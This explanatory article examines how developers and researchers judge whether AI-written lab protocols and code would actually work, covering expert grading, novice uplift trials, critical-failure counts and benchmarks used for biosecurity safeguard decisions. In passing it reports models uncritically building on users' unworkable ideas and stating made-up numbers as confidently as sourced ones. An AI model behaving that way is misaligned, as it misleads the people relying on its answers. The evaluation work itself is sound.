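# Telling whether an AI model's technical instructions would work in practice

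## What does it mean for instructions to work?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write technical instructions on request: laboratory protocols, repair guides and computer programs, sometimes including programs that break into other people's computers. Developers and governments want to know whether those instructions would work in practice, because a model that can get an untrained person through a dangerous procedure needs stronger safeguards than one that only writes convincing text about it. Specialists can read the instructions and score them (expert grading), often against a written list of criteria called a rubric, or another AI model can score them. Scientists can follow a protocol in a wet lab, a laboratory for physical work with biological or chemical samples, or evaluators can give it to novices and watch. Anyone can test software by running it.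 These methods regularly give different results, partly because people mean different things by "work".

In *Not wanted*, a humorous column for a laboratory magazine, Partridge describes asking an early version of ChatGPT for a recipe for phosphate-buffered saline, a salt solution that biologists use every day and that has countless recipes online. The answer had a short explanation, six clear steps and a note on the purity of the ingredients, and it could have passed for a page from a lab book. It called for distilled water instead of deionised, and it left out potassium chloride, which technicians sometimes leave out too because the buffer still works without it. But the phosphate concentrations were off by a factor of about four, which spoils the solution because phosphate holds the acidity steady.

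A critical failure is an error or omission that would by itself make the whole procedure fail. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) builds a test of everyday how-to instructions around this idea, and counts severe vagueness as a critical failure, along with wrong or missing steps.

### Five properties that people confuse

Instructions are plausible if they read as correct to someone who has not carried them out. Instructions can easily meet this standard and still fail, and even strong models have trouble telling when they will. In *LabCompiler*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took sound biology protocols and introduced one error into each, for instance by changing a temperature or deleting a step, while keeping the surrounding text natural. They then asked models to find and repair the error. When the error was a wrong parameter or reagent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 named the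 type of error in 79% of protocols, and its repairs scored 61 out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol named the type in 73%, and its repairs scored 53. When a vague phrase replaced a specific amount, both models identified the problem less than half the time.

Instructions can be factually correct and still be useless if they are incomplete. For example, Chang and colleagues marked as a failure a model's recipe for glazed nuts that didn't specify the critical cooking times and heat settings. Human experts often leave out necessary details too. In *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (2021), Errington, Denis and colleagues describe their attempt to repeat 193 experiments from prominent papers. None of the papers gave enough detail for the team to write a protocol without contacting the original authors. Reviewers approved the protocols the team eventually wrote,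 but 67% of them still needed changes once laboratory work began.

Instructions are executable if they produce the stated result when a specified person or machine follows them with specified resources. A protocol that works for a human may not work for a robot. *PRISM* (2026) points out that most model-written protocols are ordinary prose or loose pseudocode, which someone has to translate by hand into the formats that laboratory robots accept. Correctly formatted instructions may still not work. In *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026), an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) wrote valid robot instructions but assumed, without saying so, that a balance did not need zeroing.

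Instructions that work should also be repeatable, giving the same result on another day and when someone else follows them. In *A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays* (Niepel, Hafner and colleagues, 2019), five research centres received identical cells, identical drugs and a detailed protocol for measuring how strongly the drugs slow cell growth. The centres' first estimates of potency differed by up to 200-fold. One centre had substituted a common indirect method of counting cells, which agreed with direct counting for only some drugs. Another centre's image software counted dead cells as living. After the team had traced such causes, a newly hired technician with no experience of the method matched results from two years earlier.

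### Executable by whom, with what, in how many tries

The definition of "executable" leaves some details open, and whether instructions qualify can depend on how one specifies them. In a test reported in OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), human scientists and a robot each followed the same model-modified protocol for copying DNA in bacteria. The robot produced roughly a tenth as many bacterial colonies, but the improvement over the standard method was nearly the same, 2.4-fold for the humans and 2.1-fold for the robot. The robot's run would be a success for someone who needs to know which of two protocols is better, but it might not be for someone who needs a certain number of colonies.

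Experts differ from novices largely in their tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Experts fill gaps in a protocol without noticing them and ignore advice that makes no sense at the bench, while novices can do neither. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes how an early version of the set-up ran into this problem when the model kept telling novices to press a red button on equipment that had no red button.

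Studies with novices usually measure uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than with their other resources, such as the internet. Uplift depends on more than the quality of the instructions. Excellent instructions give no uplift if a search engine turns up equally good ones. A flawed protocol can still help if it gets someone past the point where they would have given up.

Whether instructions work depends as much on how many attempts the follower gets as on who the follower is. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as software agents on 467 tasks that involve calls to web services, with five tries at each task. Every model scored between 85% and 92% when a task counted as solved if any try succeeded, but scores ranged from 42% to 86% when all five tries had to succeed. The first measure is more relevant to an attacker who can retry unnoticed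 for weeks, and the second to one who gets a single chance before someone notices.

Whether instructions work also depends on how success is defined. In a trial with 153 novices, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) required human cells to survive three successive transfers for full success in one task, but only one transfer for an intermediate milestone. Computer security has a simpler, yes-or-no test. An exploit is input or code that uses a software flaw to make a system do what it should not. In a capture-the-flag exercise, or CTF, the solver proves that an exploit worked by retrieving a hidden string, the flag.

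### The arithmetic of chained steps

Suppose a protocol has 20 steps, each with an independent 97% chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.97^20, or about 54%. A grader who scores each step and averages the scores will report 97%. Both figures are accurate, but only the 54% measures end-to-end success, which means reaching the final result.

In general, the chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ, where p is the chance of getting each step right. The chance of success falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At 97% accuracy per step, it drops below 50% at step 23. At 99%, it does so at step 69, a figure that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also gives. So two percentage points of accuracy per step, which would barely show in a step-by-step grade, triple the length of procedure that a model can get right half the time. *The Illusion of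 Diminishing Returns* (2025) likewise says of models in general that gains that look small on single steps can be large over a long task.

All of this assumes that a single error is fatal, but often someone notices the error and fixes it. If the follower fixes half the errors before they do damage, each step leaves a lasting error 1.5% of the time instead of 3%, and the 20-step procedure succeeds about 74% of the time. Fixing four errors in five raises that to 89%.

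Late repairs are harder to count. Wang and colleagues use a simple probability model in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error then has a 5% chance per step of permanently ruining the run. Without repair, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If each step also has a 25% chance of correcting the error, about six in ten do. They chose these probabilities for illustration, and their evidence from real runs is less encouraging. In 72% of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. But the sample included only failed runs, so we can't use it to estimate how often agents catch their mistakes and go on to succeed.

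Fixing a mistake also depends on noticing it in time. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes the Los Alamos pilot, in which the first two days generally ended with an overnight incubation, and growth or no growth indicated success or failure. A mistake made in the morning could go unnoticed until the next day, and an empty plate does not show which step went wrong.

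Independence is the shakier assumption. Wan and colleagues could test it directly because their tasks came both singly and in chains of up to 20. The model GPT-5.5 solved about 95% of the single tasks, which under independence predicts 35% success on a 20-task chain, but it achieved 73%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, since a chain could pass even if some intermediate results were wrong. The rest plausibly arises because a model that succeeds on the early parts of a given chain tends to succeed on the later parts too. Across all the models, success still fell from 93% on single tasks to 74% on chains of 20, even after the team set aside chains that no model could pass.

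Researchers also dispute how the risk of failure changes during a task. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that the risk stays constant. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and the tasks it completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. By 2026 Ord had concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a mixture of hard tasks, where agents fail quickly, and easy ones, where they seldom fail, would make the risk appear to decline even if it were constant within each task. Only repeated runs of the same task can distinguish the two explanations. The formula pⁿ is therefore best treated as a warning about step-by-step grades, not as a forecast.

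### Two ways for a grade to be wrong

A false positive is a set of instructions that passes the grader but fails in practice. The saline recipe would be a false positive for any reader who did not check the phosphate. A false negative is a set that the grader marks down but that works in practice. A likely example comes from OpenAI's experiment, where the model proposed a way of handling fragile cells that practitioners generally avoid. It raised the efficiency of that stage more than thirty-fold, but a specialist scoring the step on paper could easily have called it a mistake.

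Graders are sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient, even on household tasks. In early rounds, many of the graders Chang and colleagues hired either flagged every difference from a reference procedure as critical or missed indisputable failures because the text flowed well. Their agreement was 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Better training and a selection test raised it to 0.59.

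False positives and false negatives do not cancel out. If 10 of 100 protocols would work, and a grader is right about 80% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones, the grader passes 8 that work and 18 that do not, and rejects 2 that work. The reported success rate is 26%, but the true rate is 10%. As working protocols become rarer, false positives make up a larger share of those the grader passes.

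Developers use such results to decide how strong a model's safeguards must be. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said that stronger safeguards are required. False positives can make a model appear to have crossed a threshold it has not reached, which deprives legitimate biologists and security researchers of a useful tool. False negatives can leave a dangerous model with weak safeguards. The second mistake looks worse because an attacker needs only one set of instructions that works, but the attacker must also pick it out from plausible ones that fail, which a novice would struggle to do.

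### Why software is cheap to check and biology is not

For software, an evaluator can run the instructions against a copy of the target and have a program check, without human judgement, whether they did what they should. The evaluator can then reset the copy and repeat the test. Wan and colleagues collected 44,362 runs this way, and even on the longest chains the average run cost between 0.4 and 17 cents. The checks also need testing, since a reviewer who tried to fool the team's finished grader succeeded six times. The team could fix those faults and confirm each fix by running the attack again.

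Biology has no such reset. OpenAI chose its DNA-copying experiment partly because one cycle takes only a day or two, which is fast for the field. The first screen measured each variant only once, and many of the gains shrank when the team retested the eight best. Trials with people take longer. The novice trial by Hong and colleagues took 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Errington and colleagues worked from 2013 to 2020 and completed 50 of their 193 planned experiments.

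Simulators can do some of the testing. Li and colleagues checked model-written robot code against the limits of the devices and, where one existed, a simulator, and about half of Claude Opus 5's code passed. A pass shows that the machine can make the movements, but not that the cells will grow. For the procedures that worry governments most, a real test would be dangerous, so the Los Alamos team, like others, used a harmless stand-in. Much of the evidence about biology therefore comes from people reading protocols that nobody has carried out.

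## Can experts tell by reading the instructions?

Specialists usually read such protocols as part of a controlled experiment. An evaluator sets a task, such as writing a complete protocol. Some participants can use a model and the internet, while a control group can use only the internet. The specialists score the written answers against a rubric, preferably without knowing who had the model. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' average scores. Some evaluators also have the model write an answer by itself, which the specialists score the same way.

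### From a written plan to a score

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024), an early study of this kind, describes its grading in unusual detail. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It gave a random half of each group access to its model GPT-4. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat. Each task concerned a different organism and process, so that nobody could combine the answers into a working recipe.

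Gryphon also wrote the rubric, which had ten-point scales. Accuracy measured whether an answer included all the key steps, and completeness measured whether it included the tacit details needed to carry them out. A third scale rewarded new approaches. On the accuracy scale, a participant who missed a preliminary step got no points for the more advanced steps in that part of the task, because someone who fails at the start never reaches them. This makes the grade a closer measure of end-to-end success than an average over steps would be.

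A virologist with more than ten years' experience in assessing dangerous research scored the answers without knowing which came from people with GPT-4. Without this blinding, a grader who expects models to be dangerous or useless might score accordingly. A second expert confirmed the scores, and a model grader checked them again. The second expert's check is weaker than an independent score would be, because an expert who confirms a score presumably already knows what it is.

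For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had four specialists in biology and four in security read each attack plan and separately score its feasibility from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The specialists then met for two days. For each plan, the one who had given the lowest score explained why, the one who had given the highest replied, and the others added what those two had missed. Everyone then scored the plan again.

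Mouton and colleagues combined the biology score b and the security score s into a geometric mean, √(b × s), so that a high score on one could not fully make up for a low score on the other. One team scored 4.50 for the operational side of its plan and 1.25 for the biology. Its geometric mean was 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

### What the 2024 studies found

With GPT-4, the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of ten and their completeness by 0.82. The students' accuracy rose by 0.25 and their completeness by 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, although it noted that a single test of total accuracy would have given a significant result. The experts had a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students had the ordinary version, so the experts' larger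 gains may come from the version they used.

It is hard to know what a gain of 0.88 means in practice. OpenAI wrote that, in principle, only a score of 10 indicates that a step would succeed. Very few participants scored 9 or 10 on any task except the first, which was about coming up with ideas. The company chose 8 as its level of concern. On almost every task, more people reached 8 with GPT-4 than without it, but again the differences were not significant.

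The RAND study was a red-team exercise, in which people play an attacker. Twelve teams of three researchers worked on four scenarios, with seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person to write each plan. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a model. The teams without a model averaged 3.52 on the nine-point scale and those with one averaged 3.30, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.64). No plan reached the "satisfactory" range, which starts at 7.

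These numbers don't rule out that a model helps somewhat. Mouton and colleagues estimate that the study could detect a difference of about one point, and that confirming one of 0.22 would have taken a sample ten times larger. Who was in a team mattered more than whether it had a model. Two extra teams had a model but no substantial experience with biology or language models, and their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25.

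OpenAI suggested that its unrestricted model, larger sample and different rubric might explain why it found a mild gain and RAND found none. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that neither study was definitive because both had serious limitations. Both studies tested models from 2023, so their results are now of historical interest, but developers still use much the same study design.

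### Counting critical failures

Anthropic has published the longest series of such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, describes an early one. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, either with the internet alone or with a version of Anthropic's model Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The institute listed no such trial for the other six developers, so it apparently did not count OpenAI's study from the year before.

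Anthropic then moved to a harder task, also designed by Deloitte, in which biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons background write a full protocol for a difficult virology procedure. By 2026 the rubric had 96 points and 18 gates, the places where a critical failure could occur. Graders therefore give each protocol a score for how much of it is right and a count of its critical failures.

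The first three results below come from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5. A system card is the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. Anthropic added results for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and for Claude Mythos Preview that April.

| Model the participants used | Average score (maximum 1) | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.40 | 9.6 |
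| Claude Opus 4 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 4.3 |

People with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as a control group that had only the internet. A typical protocol from the group with the model earned two thirds of the available points but still contained almost six critical failures.

In the trial of Mythos Preview, 12 participants had access to the model and six had only the internet. The protocols written with the model were significantly better, but the best of them still had two critical failures, and nobody produced a complete protocol. When Anthropic had the model do the task alone five times, it averaged 4.0 critical failures, so the biologists who worked with it did not noticeably reduce that number.

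If a protocol has the same independent chance of passing each of the 18 gates, an average of 4.3 failures implies a 76% chance of passing each gate and about a 0.7% chance of passing all 18. An average of 1.8 failures, the level Anthropic has treated as notable since early 2026, implies a 15% chance of passing all 18. For half of all protocols to have no critical failures, the average would have to fall to about 0.7. In practice, the gates are unlikely to be independent. If most participants fail at the same few gates, a model that learns to handle those could improve the results very quickly.

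Part of the apparent trend in the table, which has one exception, comes from differences between the trials other than the model used. Participants had two days in the Opus 4 trial, four in the Opus 4.5 trial and three in the later ones. The ratios that Anthropic reported imply that the control group, which had no model, scored about 0.27 with two days and about 0.34 with four. The extra time or a different set of people accounts for that difference.

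In the card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic also changed the Opus 4.5 group's score from 0.67 to 0.61 and its critical failures from 5.8 to 5.6, without explaining why. With only about ten people in each group, a difference of one critical failure between two models doesn't mean much. In every round, though, protocols with better scores still contained several fatal errors.

### Plans with no answer key

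Deloitte could list 18 fatal mistakes because the virology procedure is known and published. Nobody can write such a list for an untried procedure, so graders of new plans have to rely on their general experience.

Anthropic's trials of new plans have still had similar results. In one, 20 molecular biologists had up to 20 hours to design novel biological workflows, one group with a model and the other with the internet. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but the graders did not broadly judge any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. In another, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Anthropic reported that outside experts found technical gaps in even the best plans. The graders also noticed that the model sometimes built on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

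In June 2026, Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Mythos 5 with five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams said the model had helped them a good deal with most steps, but graders found critical gaps in all five plans. A smaller chemistry trial compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. The model helped significantly there too, although reviewers found arithmetic errors and estimates that changed when someone repeated the question.

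A harmless exercise from the same series reveals more about the graders. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams outscored all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

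Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a repeat of the exercise with five teams. This time the specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell which submissions came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and its partner, Frontier Design Group, concluded that generalists with the model largely overcome their lack of expertise.

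That may be right, but the scores would be the same if the specialists' plans were better in ways that a reader cannot see. There is a hint of this in the exercise. The specialists noticed that several resistance genes act on connected pathways and impose a trade-off, which the model had not mentioned. Anthropic calls such points minor technical nuances. They may be minor on paper, but only an experiment with living plants could show whether they determine if the strategy works.

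### Do graders agree with each other?

If two competent specialists grade the same plan very differently, at least one is wrong about whether it would work. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance. For two graders, it is (a − c) / (1 − c), where a is the share of cases on which they agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance.

The correction is especially important when nearly every plan is bad. Suppose two graders each reject 90% of plans. They would agree on 82% of them even if they rejected plans at random, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If they actually agree on 90%, the statistic is only 0.44.

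Published figures on how closely graders agree when they work independently are hard to find for weapons-related plans. OpenAI had a second expert confirm the first expert's scores, which doesn't measure independent agreement. Anthropic often reports what several graders concluded together. The trained graders hired by Chang and colleagues reached an agreement score of 0.59 on household instructions, which covered tasks such as cooking that most people have some experience with.

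Mouton and colleagues say that their eight adjudicators generally agreed on most plans before they met, and that discussion changed the scores only modestly. Some agreement was to be expected, since all the plans scored in the lower two thirds of the scale. The discussion lowered scores by more than half a point on average, which is more than twice the difference between the teams with and without a model. This may be because a single reader had noticed a flaw that the others had missed, or because the harshest critic always spoke first.

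An equal drop in every plan's score would not affect the comparison between the groups, but a drop that misses some plans affects how they rank. The highest score in the study, 5.24, went to an extra team of people with a lot of experience with language models. Their plan arrived late, so only four adjudicators scored it, and they did not discuss it. If it had lost half a point like the others, it would have ranked below a plan that scored 5.11.

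Anthropic's expert reviewers also differ in their ratings. They explore a dangerous scenario with the model and then rate its help from 0 (no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Of three chemists who tested Mythos 5.1, two gave it a 3 (comparable to a knowledgeable expert) and one gave it a 0. Each expert had a different conversation with the model, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the graders and how much from the answers they got.

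Even if experts agreed, they could all be wrong. Averaging several graders' scores evens out their individual quirks but doesn't correct a mistake that the whole field shares. For example, a panel could have unanimously rejected the unusual way of handling fragile cells that worked in OpenAI's wet-lab experiment.

### Detail and confidence

Graders can only score what is on the page, and models write a lot. In the 2024 study, participants with GPT-4 gave longer answers with more relevant details. OpenAI pointed out that people who search the internet don't always write down every detail they find, even when they consider it important. The higher completeness scores might therefore reflect longer answers rather than greater knowledge. Blinding doesn't fix this, because graders who don't know which participants had the model can still see how long each answer is.

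The same effect can make a model look worse. On one automated virology task, also scored with a rubric, Mythos 5 got 0.77, down from 0.81 for the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic traced the drop to shorter answers that left out small steps that earned points on the rubric, and did not believe that the model's ability had declined. Whether those steps matter depends on the reader's expertise.

Confident wording causes a different problem. The chemists who tested Mythos 5 found that it presented numbers with equal confidence whether it had taken them from a source, estimated them from nearby values or made them up. They could tell which only by working the numbers out again independently. A grader reading a plan with dozens of such numbers has to do the same or trust the ones that look reasonable. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview concluded that the model helps most where the user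 knows least, but one of the testers cautioned that people may simply be bad at spotting errors outside their own field. Graders could have the same difficulty with a plan that spans several fields.

### When nobody may run the plan

Reading may be the only way to check the most dangerous procedures. Carrying out a weapons protocol to see whether it works would endanger people and would be a crime in most countries. Even the written exercise has risks, because each repetition exposes more people to dangerous information. OpenAI limited its study to 100 participants partly for that reason, and it kept the tasks and the rubric secret. As a result, outside specialists can't regrade the answers to see whether they would reach the same scores.

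This is a good reason to use expert grading, but it doesn't make the grades more accurate. No one ran the plans in any of these trials, so the graders never learned which of the errors they flagged would have been fatal, or which errors they had missed. They probably missed some, since most of the approved protocols in the attempt to repeat cancer experiments needed changes in the lab. Anthropic warned that writing a protocol "may correlate poorly to real-world execution", and later wrote that even a protocol with a perfect score would leave a significant gap, because the procedure is difficult for experts too.

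A low grade from a specialist is more informative than a high one. A specialist who points to a missing step or an impossible quantity gives a reason the plan would fail, which others can check. If the specialist finds nothing wrong, the plan may still fail because of a mistake they overlooked or a problem that only appears in the lab.

Even a real critical failure makes the instructions fail only if the person following them doesn't notice it. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Experts who developed scenarios with the model rated the results as largely feasible, whereas a group of Anthropic's own science fellows produced only marginally feasible plans in a similar task. The experts may have been generous because they were rating their own work, but they could also correct the model's errors. A count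 of critical failures therefore better predicts what would happen if a novice copied the protocol than what an expert could do with it.

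## Can question tests, other models or software do the checking?

Expert grading takes days of specialists' time for every trial, so developers do much of their testing with methods that need less of it. They ask a model questions with known answers, have another model grade what it writes, or use software to check whether a laboratory robot could carry out a protocol it wrote.

### Questions about failed experiments

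The Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio and its partners published in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and the solver must pick out all the true ones and no false ones. Random guessing gets a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question about one time in a thousand.

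The virologists who took the test had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues. They averaged 22%. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 44% and beat 94% of them, even within their own specialities.

These scores are low partly because the marking is all-or-nothing. If every question had seven statements and a solver judged each one independently, a score of 22% would mean judging 81% of statements correctly, and a score of 44% would mean 89%. So the test doesn't show that virologists are usually wrong about virology. Strict marking is still reasonable, because one mistaken belief can ruin a procedure.

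ProtocolQA tests the ability to find and fix mistakes in written protocols. It is part of LAB-Bench, a collection of biology tests that the non-profit FutureHouse released in 2024. Each question gives a protocol with a deliberate error and describes a bad result, and the solver has to work out how to fix the protocol. The original questions were multiple choice. OpenAI later removed the options and gave the questions to 19 scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience, whose median score was 42%. Their consensus answers scored 54%.

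Models have since come close to the maximum score on parts of LAB-Bench, so *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) introduced harder versions of those tests, including 125 new protocol questions. Specialists took real protocols, some of them unpublished, and planted errors that would clearly make the experiment fail, such as a changed incubation temperature. The solver must name a single error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes. Across all of LABBench2, models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the older tests, depending on the model and the type of task.

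Even the harder version helps the solver a lot by revealing that the experiment failed, how it failed, and that one error explains the failure. Someone following a model's protocol at home learns this only after the failure, if at all. The tests also measure whether a model can repair somebody else's protocol, which is a different skill from writing one that works. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, cites a 2025 microscopy study in which scores on subject questions did not reliably predict laboratory competence.

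### Novices who score below the model they are using

A model's score also doesn't show how well a person would do with its help. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer. The novices sometimes had only the internet and sometimes also had several models from 2025, including o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on long design and coding tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest.

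Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices went from 5% to 28%, above the virologists' score. With models, they beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score, but they had ample time, while the experts had at most half an hour per question.

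Yet the novices often did worse than the models alone. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, the figures were 61% and 42%. Most novices tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Some of the gap may also exist because the researchers could pick the best model after marking the answers, while a novice using several models had to guess which one to believe.

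Two results were exceptions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. The researchers stopped collecting data on this exam early because some participants had found questions from it online. On a long virology design task, access to models made no significant difference. Everyone in that task received the key scientific paper at the start, which may have left little for the models to add. The researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions.

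When the novices said they were 100% confident in an answer, they were right about 45% of the time with models and about 35% without. This supports the suspicion that novices would struggle to pick out the protocols that work. Better scores may not carry over to laboratory work either. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that models often gave novices wrong advice in a 2025 laboratory trial.

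### Tasks from real laboratory records

Specialists who write test questions tend to choose problems with neat answers. Newer tests start from records of actual work. Scientists plan and document experiments in software from the company Benchling, where they often adapt published protocols. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) compared the published versions with the adapted ones and turned the differences into 149 tasks. The model receives the published protocol and a question worded as a scientist might ask it. It has to work out what to change and which later steps the change affects.

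At least two reviewers with doctorates and three years of laboratory work checked each task. Claude Opus 5 earned 59% of the available points, and the other eight models earned between 34% and 47%. Models did better at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence than at tasks where the answer depended on an expert's sense of which approach was most likely to work.

Claude Opus 5 would have scored 75% if only the best of ten attempts had counted, but a user would have to recognise the best answer to benefit from this. The 59% score is also hard to judge because no specialists took the test. Sivakumar and colleagues deliberately chose difficult tasks, so the models might do better on everyday adjustments.

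*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, is a smaller test of how well AI agents decide what to do next. It uses 20 decisions from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects. The agents saw the evidence that the laboratory had at the time, but not what it decided. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the grading criteria. Across the five agents tested, answers met 47% of the criteria about identifying what something was, but only 21% of those that required choosing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

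OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks on the routine work of reading results, using raw experimental data. The Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技 reports in *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) that the tasks came from experiments at Ligo, an enzyme-design company, and included photographs of gels and of bacterial colonies on plates. GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the points, up from 43.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

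Some of the remaining errors were basic. In one task, GPT-6 Astra distinguished two patterns in a gel but matched them to the wrong samples, so it picked the wrong colony. In another, it missed some colonies and counted some empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high. A correct protocol can still fail if the person following it asks the model to read an intermediate result and gets a wrong answer.

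### Wrong answers in the answer key

A question test is unreliable if its answer key contains many errors. In 2025 FutureHouse checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. For about 29% of them, it found published evidence that directly contradicted the official answer. If those answers are all wrong, a solver who answers every question correctly would score only about 71%. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the key gave oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a few atoms.

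Selecting questions for the exam that leading models had failed probably made this worse, because a model that answers correctly is marked as failing when the answer key is wrong. If 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys, and models fail all of those but only 20% of the sound ones, about 21% of the selected questions will have wrong keys. Any test that discards easy questions runs this risk. Reilly and colleagues, for instance, reworked tasks that a model could pass trivially.

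Another problem with tests based on laboratory records is that the answer key comes from what the scientists did. Their choice may have been sensible without being the only good one, and a model with a better idea would lose points. In the test by Reilly and colleagues, 182 of the 406 criteria were not met by any agent, so the researchers checked whether some were unreasonable. For five decisions that every agent had got wrong, they added one sentence to the task, pointing to evidence that was already there. GPT-6 Astra then got all five right.

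This suggests that a model can reach the laboratory's answers, but it doesn't show that those answers were the best ones. Some of the hints revealed much of the answer. In one task, most agents had designed the right experiment but ranked it second, and the hint told the agent to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander. Gamow Labs, the company behind the test, ran each hinted task only once, and it also sells this kind of data.

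Requiring experts to agree removes some errors, but not those that most experts share. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues), a set of 750 tasks from OpenAI and Tacit Labs, required either an answer that reviewers could verify or at least 90% agreement among specialists.

Some answer keys come from the models being tested. *PRISM* scored written plans for copying DNA against a plan by GPT-5 that a biologist had approved. GPT-5 was therefore guaranteed a perfect score under those conditions, and other models could lose points for reasonable differences from its plan.

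The safest answer key is an experimental result that nobody has published. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test for which OpenAI collected 21 such results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the result supports the hypothesis. The model can't have memorised the answer, and the answer doesn't depend on a specialist's opinion. However, 21 results are very few, and a model that can predict an outcome may still be unable to tell someone how to produce it.

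### Models as graders

Marking multiple-choice answers takes no judgement, but someone has to read a free-form protocol. Developers increasingly leave this to a model grader, an AI model that scores another model's output. A grader that only rates an answer as good or bad tends to reward fluent writing, so evaluators give it a rubric and ask about one criterion at a time. The rubrics for LifeSciBench, for example, average 25 criteria per task. In BenchBench-Protocol, the grader receives the task, the rubric and the answer, and gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each criterion. Sivakumar and colleagues chose this coarse scale because it makes model graders more consistent.

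Even a perfectly consistent grader can pass a protocol that would fail. Liu and colleagues count a task as passed if the answer earns 70% of the points. By that standard, OpenAI's specialised model GPT-Rosalind passed 36% of tasks, with an average score of 58%. For a laboratory protocol, the missing 30% could include a critical failure. Deloitte avoided this problem in Anthropic's trials by counting critical failures separately, so a high score elsewhere couldn't make up for one.

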